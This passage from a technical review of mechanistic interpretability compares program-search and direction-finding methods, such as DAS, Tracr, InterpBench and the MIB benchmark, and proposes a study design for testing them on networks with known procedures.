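But a program's length depends on the language it is written in. To check whether ten whole numbers from 1 to 10 are all different, Python can count the distinct values with `len(set(x)) == 10` or sort the list with `sorted(x) == list(range(1, 11))`. Counting is shorter in Python, but sorting might be shorter in a language that has a sorting operation and no sets. Adding a translator of fixed length converts any program from one language to another, but for programs this small, the translator may be longer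 than the program. Researchers should therefore choose the language before the search, preferably one whose operations resemble the network's, such as RASP for transformers.

Even in a fixed language, brevity can favour the wrong explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with an input $X$ that is 0 or 1. Two components, $A$ and $B$, both copy $X$, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Setting either component to zero never changes the output, so "the network uses only $A$" and "the network uses only $B$" both pass an ablation test. They are equally short, and exchanging $A$ and $B$ leaves the network unchanged, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer either. But when $X$ is 0, setting $A$ to 1 changes the output to 1, which refutes the explanation that uses only $B$. Setting $B$ to 1 refutes the other in the same way. The remaining explanation is that the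 network uses both components, and it is the longest of the three.

### Interventions on which the rivals disagree

In that example, it was easy to see which interventions would help. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, automate the choice with a method called Interventional Separation Selection:

1. Collect every candidate that fits the observations so far.
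2. Give each possible intervention a cost, based on how much it changes the observed situation, and set a maximum cost.
3. Find the cheapest intervention on which at least two candidates disagree.
4. Carry it out on the real system and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the remaining candidates agree on every allowed intervention up to the maximum cost.

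If the true program was among the original candidates, every survivor correctly predicts the results of all those interventions, including the ones nobody ran. Several candidates may survive, but their differences don't affect these predictions. No intervention with a yes-or-no result is guaranteed to rule out more than half the candidates, so separating 1,000 programs takes at least ten interventions in the worst case. Finding an intervention that separates two candidates is computationally intractable in general, but limiting how many variables can be changed at once makes it manageable.

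Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers. Each image showed three handwritten digits, and the size of the first determined which of the other two the network should classify as large or small. In the observed images, large digits were reddish and small ones greenish, so a network could solve the task using either shape or colour. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers differed from the shape rule's 26% of the time.

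The main test used 18 networks, each with one unit per digit, and ten images per network. The candidate programs differed in how these units might respond to shape and colour. An average of 13.6 edits per image was enough to predict the network's output to within 0.05 for every edit up to the chosen cost. Random edits had a total cost about eight times as high. The resulting guarantee was correct in all 1,728 runs where the true program was among the candidates.

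The method can fail badly when none of the candidate programs is correct. Three of the networks had a hidden second route for the first digit, so overwriting that digit's unit did not change the output, although all the candidates predicted that it would. The method's targeted tests never check an assumption that all the candidates share. With a larger maximum cost, 97% of runs that allowed such overwriting ended in a false guarantee. Twenty random interventions exposed 69% of these false guarantees, so a researcher should run some random tests even when targeted ones seem more efficient.

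The networks were also unusually convenient to study because each digit had a known unit. In a language model, the researcher would first need an alignment map, which could be wrong.

### Error bounds that allow for stopping early

Often a researcher only wants to show that a program agrees with a network on, say, at least 90% of interventions. Ordinary error bounds aren't valid if the researcher checks the score during testing and stops when it looks good, because each check is another chance for the score to look good by luck. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* provides bounds that remain valid however often the researcher checks.

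The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers and how to score each test from 0 to 1. The simpler of the paper's two bounds divides the allowed risk of error among all possible stopping points. After 1,000 tests, an ordinary 95% bound of this type has a margin of 4.3 percentage points, while the bound that allows early stopping has a margin of 9.5 points.

The better bound uses imaginary bets. To test whether the true agreement rate could be $m$, the researcher starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each test by

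$$1 + \lambda(s - m)$$

where $s$ is 1 if program and network agree and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is a stake chosen before the test. If the true rate is $m$, the bets gain nothing on average, and the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The researcher can therefore reject $m$ as soon as it does. With the paper's maximum stake of one half, each agreement multiplies the capital against a rate of 90% by 1.05, so 62 agreements in a row are enough to reject 90% and everything below it.

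This bound needed far fewer tests in the paper's experiments, which included simplified digit networks and circuits for the sentences about Mary and John:

| Claim | Tests with the simpler bound | Tests with betting |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of the digit network agrees with it at least 90% of the time | 889 | 64 |
| A version with half the units in one layer agrees at least 95% of the time | 9,849 | 342 |
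| Thirteen heads in GPT-2 Small recover at least 95% of the behaviour | more than 2,000 | 357 |
| Three heads recover at least 95% | more than 2,000 | 840 |

The digit results are for mild swaps. The paper's method also lets the researcher concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, then reweight the results so that they still apply to the declared distribution. In a direct comparison, this was no faster than random sampling on the median run, either at rejecting a poor simplification or at certifying a good one.

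A researcher who picks the best of $K$ programs can correct for the search by dividing the permitted risk by $K$. With 1,000 programs, the capital has to reach 20,000 instead of 20, which takes 203 agreements in a row instead of 62.

The bounds give no way to choose between programs that fit equally well. The last two rows show certified circuits for the same behaviour, one with three heads and one with thirteen, and two incompatible programs could likewise both be certified. The paper acknowledges that it addresses how well a score has been estimated, not whether the explanation is the right one.

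### Comparing networks without naming the program

Sun and Toneva avoid choosing a program at all. They ask whether two networks have the same interpretation, without first writing it down. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if any network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all such networks, so they approximate the idea:

1. Make variants of each network by changing components that don't matter for the task.
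2. Record the activations of the two networks and their variants on the same inputs.
3. Measure how well a linear map can convert one network's activations into another's.
4. Check whether each network is closer to its own variant than to the other network, and repeat with new variants.

Sun and Toneva call this score congruity. It is near 1 if the two networks share an interpretation, because each should then be closer to its own variant only about half the time. It is 0 if each network is always closer to its own variant.

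Across 600 transformers with known procedures for checking lists of ten numbers, congruity was high between networks that ran the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 between networks that sorted the list by different procedures, and 0.01 between networks that sorted and networks that counted. The measure therefore detected a difference that output agreement had missed, and showed that some procedures are more alike than others.

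They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes on the sentences about Mary and John. Earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If these scores reflect the algorithms the models use, researchers could study Pythia-160M and apply the result to the much larger Pythia-2.8B. But models in one family also share an architecture and training data, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they use. A task that both families solve in the same way would be a useful control.

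The method requires knowing which components don't matter, so it depends on finding a circuit, which is itself ambiguous. Also, if four programs fit the small model equally well, a high score leaves all four as candidates for the large one. To help choose between them, a researcher could build a set of networks known to run each program and measure which set the unexplained network most resembles. Sun and Toneva compared their 600 transformers only with one another, but those transformers would suit this test.

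## Programs and directions compared

A program specifies which variables a network computes and how it combines them, while a direction specifies where the network stores one of those variables. Most good explanations need both. When Feucht and colleagues studied how Llama-3.1-8B adds six months to August, their program included an intermediate sum, 14. The directions let them test the program by copying that sum into other prompts, rather than only by comparing the program's output with Llama's answers. They needed the program to explain how the subspace defined by those directions affects the month.

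Programs and directions compete only when someone offers one of them as the whole explanation. This is easy to do by accident with DAS because researchers take a well-fitting alignment map as sufficient evidence for the program they started with, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* notes.

### Networks with known programs

Researchers can check an explanation against the true program if they put that program into the network themselves. *Tracr* does this by compiling RASP code into transformer weights. It translates the operations into MLPs and attention heads, then places each one in a layer after those that compute its inputs. Each variable gets its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to those of every other variable. For a program that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", the stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the inputs, one records whether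 the current token is "x", and one holds the fraction.

In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a transformer to translate the weights of compiled transformers back into RASP code. They made the training data by compiling about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines. On 1,000 new networks, 91% of the programs the trained transformer produced ran, 73% gave the same outputs as the original program, and 26% were identical to it.

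The gap between 73% and 26% is hard to interpret. Some differences are trivial. In one case, the translator wrote "the absolute value of x" where the original had "x if x is positive, otherwise 0", for a variable that is never negative. But Thurnherr and Riesen did not test whether the programs' intermediate variables matched the network's, so other programs may reach the same outputs by a different algorithm. Matching the outputs may also be easier than it sounds, because in a sample of 10,000 of the random programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program, although only about 5% had duplicate code.

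A bigger objection is that compiled weights are very different from trained ones. Most compiled weights are zero, and no two variables share a direction. This makes compiled networks unusually easy for direction-finding methods too, because a variable such as the fraction of "x" tokens occupies a single entry of the residual stream. Thurnherr and Riesen acknowledge the difference and add that their translator had about 1,000 times as many parameters as the networks it translated.

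*Tracr* used gradient descent to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions, aiming to make its networks more realistic. The network for the fraction of "x" tokens still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting network also remained almost perfect, but its layers' outputs no longer matched the original's (their cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match). It seemed to store each token's target position as one number, while the compiled network used a separate dimension for each possible position. The compressed network was more natural, but the program it was compiled from no longer described it as accurately.

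In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained 86 new small transformers, each to follow a known program. They based 85 on compiled programs and one on a simplified circuit for the sentences about Mary and John. Training rewards a network for giving the right outputs and for responding to interchange interventions as the program does. It penalises the network if its output changes when the researchers swap a part that has no counterpart in the program.

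Networks trained without that penalty passed the interchange tests on the matched parts, but other parts still affected the output. A perfect IIA therefore doesn't show that an explanation is complete.

The finished networks have weights distributed much like those of ordinary trained networks, and a circuit-finding algorithm behaves similarly on both. However, setting the supposedly irrelevant parts to zero changes some outputs. Gupta and colleagues take this as a possible sign that the circuits treated as correct are not entirely accurate, though they also consider zeroing unreliable. Each network performs only one small task, so it has little need to represent many features in the same space.

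Khan and colleagues' agent recovered programs fairly well from networks of this kind. There is no comparable result for directions. Gupta and colleagues tested five methods for finding circuits but left DAS to future work, because in their networks the program's variables correspond to whole heads and MLPs. They also expected sparse autoencoders to be uninformative on such small networks.

DAS could also fail on these networks because of how they were trained. Their gradients were very small, which Gupta and colleagues think may explain why some gradient-based circuit methods did badly, and DAS uses gradients too. *Tracr* recommends treating evaluations on compiled networks as "a minimum bar". This seems right for methods that pass, but a method that fails may deserve a second test on networks with normal gradients.

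### How the direction-finding methods rank

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary language models, for which no correct explanation is known. It supplies a program, and each method must find the activations that represent one of the program's variables. The score is usually interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

For multiple-choice questions, the program computes the position of the correct option and then fetches its letter. When the base and source questions differ in both position and letters, swapping in the source's position should produce one of the base's letters, while swapping in the source's answer should produce the source's letter. A method therefore can't score well on both variables by finding the same activations for each.

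DAS learns new directions for every variable. Three other methods learn which members of a fixed set to swap. The sets are neurons (here, single entries of the residual stream), principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) and SAE features. A baseline swaps the whole activation. The table gives each method's average IIA across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, in percent, with the best layer in brackets.

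| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, simple questions | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Position of the answer, school science | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Language of a city | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |
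| Carry in two-digit addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

Across all models and variables, DAS had the best average in 19 of 20 comparisons. SAE features had a lower average than neurons in all 16 comparisons that included them.

DAS's lead is unsurprising, as Mueller and colleagues say, because only DAS builds its directions from the program's predictions. Those predictions also determine the score. Averaging over layers may help DAS further, because a method that finds a variable in every layer gets a higher average, even though the variable might exist in only a few. Parasite features would also count as successes. The result for SAEs is more informative because SAE features and neurons went through the same selection procedure. It is good evidence that the features in these dictionaries are not the variables in these programs.

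Scores for the best layer can also be misleading because a high score doesn't always show where information is stored. For the final answer to a school science question, swapping the whole activation reached 100% in at least one layer of each model tested. This swap copies the answer along with everything else, so it can reach that score without anyone knowing where in the activation the answer is.

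The benchmark includes one network with a known circuit, but uses it only to test methods that look for connections. The best of these methods scored 0.81, compared with 0.44 for a random choice and 1 for a perfect score. The ranking of direction-finding methods therefore depends entirely on interventions, with no known answer to check it against.

### When the program is the problem

Every method did poorly on the carry variable. On Gemma-2-2B, the results were no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may store it non-linearly.

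*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) also looked for a carry, using Boundless DAS on pairs of four-digit problems where swapping the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. In two versions of a language model, the swap had this effect on only 1.6% and 12.5% of new problems. Scores were about as low on the problems used to select the intervention (3.1% and 9.4%), so poor generalisation alone does not explain the result.

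One possible reason is that Llama may not need a separate carry, since Feucht and colleagues found that it stores sums on several circles. If so, a better search for directions would not help, because the program includes a carry variable that the network doesn't have.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition that extended the benchmark. Only one team entered the part on variables, with two non-linear extensions of DAS. Both raised Llama's average IIA for the continent, country and language of a city by 8 to 12 percentage points. For the carry, the simpler extension scored 53%, compared with 54% for DAS, and the other has no reported score.

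Arad and colleagues ask for more controls because the gains on cities could come from the maps' flexibility rather than from variables in the model.

### What each approach needs and achieves

The approaches explain such different things that their scores can't be compared on one scale. The table lists each approach's best results and most common problems.

| Approach | Must be supplied | Search covers | Strongest test passed | Coverage reached | Typical failure |
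|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and Andreas's formulas for neurons | Labelled images and a threshold | Short logical formulas | Edited images changed the network's answer as expected | The top 0.5% of a neuron's activations, with a mean IoU of 0.099 | No label for what the neuron detects |
| Michaud and colleagues' MIPS | A small recurrent network and a task with bits or integers | Labels for hidden states, then formulas | Every output correct in testing | 32 of 62 tasks | Noisy or continuous hidden states |
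| Networks trained as programs, studied by Zhang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues | An architecture with enough parts | Which variables each part reads | Correct on all 335,922 inputs of one task | Whole small networks | Failed training, or code too long to follow |
| Decompilation by Huang and colleagues | Weights and a library of standard matrices | Which paths to keep | At least 90% of answers unchanged after pruning | 17 of 28 tasks | Dependence on layer normalisation |
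| Python for attention heads by Hayes and colleagues | Recorded attention and a language model | Python functions | Replacement inside the running model | A quarter of heads, with perplexity up 16% at best | High scores from the first token alone |
| Somani's solver checks | A program and a bounded set of inputs | Inputs where program and circuit disagree | Exact agreement on the whole set | 1,280 prompts in a rebuilt model | Backup routes outside the circuit |
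| DAS | A program and a place to look | Rotations of the activations | Swaps between different tasks | One variable at a time | Parasite features |
| Sparse autoencoders | Recorded activations | A dictionary of directions | Swaps of selected features, with an average IIA of 32 to 80% | Many directions, but no rule for combining them | Features that don't match the program's variables |

The choices a researcher makes before a search can determine its result. Zhang and colleagues trained several one-layer architectures three times on each of three tasks: a sum, parity and a simulated spring. With two attention heads and no MLP, they extracted programs for the sum and the spring in every run, but never for parity. With one head and one MLP, they succeeded in every run on the sum and parity, but never on the spring. With two heads and one MLP, they succeeded in all nine runs. In DAS, the researcher's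 choice of program can likewise determine the result, as the search for a carry shows.

### A direct comparison

No published study seems to have run both a program search and a search for directions on the same network and scored them with the same test. Li and colleagues come closest by using the failures of DAS to refine a program, but they did not compare their method with a separate program search.

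Sun and Toneva's transformers that check whether ten numbers are all different would suit such a study, because the procedure in each one is known. A tester could take ten variants of each of the six procedures and hide which procedure each variant uses. Sun and Toneva made these variants with Gupta and colleagues' technique, which favours methods that examine whole components. The tester should therefore add networks that store each variable in a subspace, a change that Gupta and colleagues propose for future work. Ten networks trained in the ordinary way would show whether the ranking also holds for networks whose procedures are unknown.

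Only 0.04% of random lists contain every number once, so a program that always outputs "no" would be right on 99.96% of them. Half of the test lists should therefore contain every number once, and the other half should be lists like these with one number changed.

Four teams would compete on each network:

1. The first searches for a RASP program, with a length limit that allows all six procedures, and matches its variables to whole components.
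2. The second uses DAS to test a list of twelve programs, made up of the six procedures and six decoys.
3. The third searches for programs and uses DAS to locate their variables.
4. The fourth trains a sparse autoencoder and fits a simple rule that predicts the answer from its features, so that directions have to serve as the whole explanation.

One good decoy answers "yes" whenever the numbers add up to 55. Every correct list has this sum, and changing one number always changes the sum, so the decoy is right on all the lists described above. Only an intervention, or a list with at least two changed numbers, can expose it.

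Each team could have 20 million runs per network, with a backward pass counted as two runs. One DAS search that goes through 4,000 pairs ten times takes 160,000 runs, because each pair needs a source run, a base run and a backward pass each time. The budget allows 125 searches, enough to look for two variables from each of the twelve programs in five places. The teams should also have equal limits on human hours and on spending on language models.

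The tester, not the teams, should choose the swaps, because a team with a flexible alignment map could get a high score on swaps it chose itself. Every team predicts the network's answer after each swap. If a team's explanation gives the swapped part no role, the team predicts "no change". I would use 2,000 swaps on which the known procedures disagree, plus 2,000 random ones to expose mistakes that all the teams share. All the lists should be new to the teams.

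To measure faithfulness, the tester would calculate the share of correct predictions separately for swaps that change the network's answer and swaps that don't, then average the two. A team that always predicted "no change" would get 50%. To measure completeness, the tester would resample every part the explanation leaves out and record the share of answers that stay the same. The tester would need to report this figure with the share of parts the explanation includes, because an explanation that includes every part would score 100%.

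On the networks with known procedures, the tester can also count how often each team identifies the right procedure. Random guessing among the six would succeed 17% of the time. A formal verifier like the one Lee and colleagues used should then check the programs that pass. Every team should also repeat its search on networks with random weights as a baseline.

The most useful result would be the third team's score relative to the first two. If the third team did much better than the first on networks that store variables in subspaces, the program search was limited by the places it covered. If it did better than the second on the ordinarily trained networks, the list of twelve programs probably left out what those networks do.
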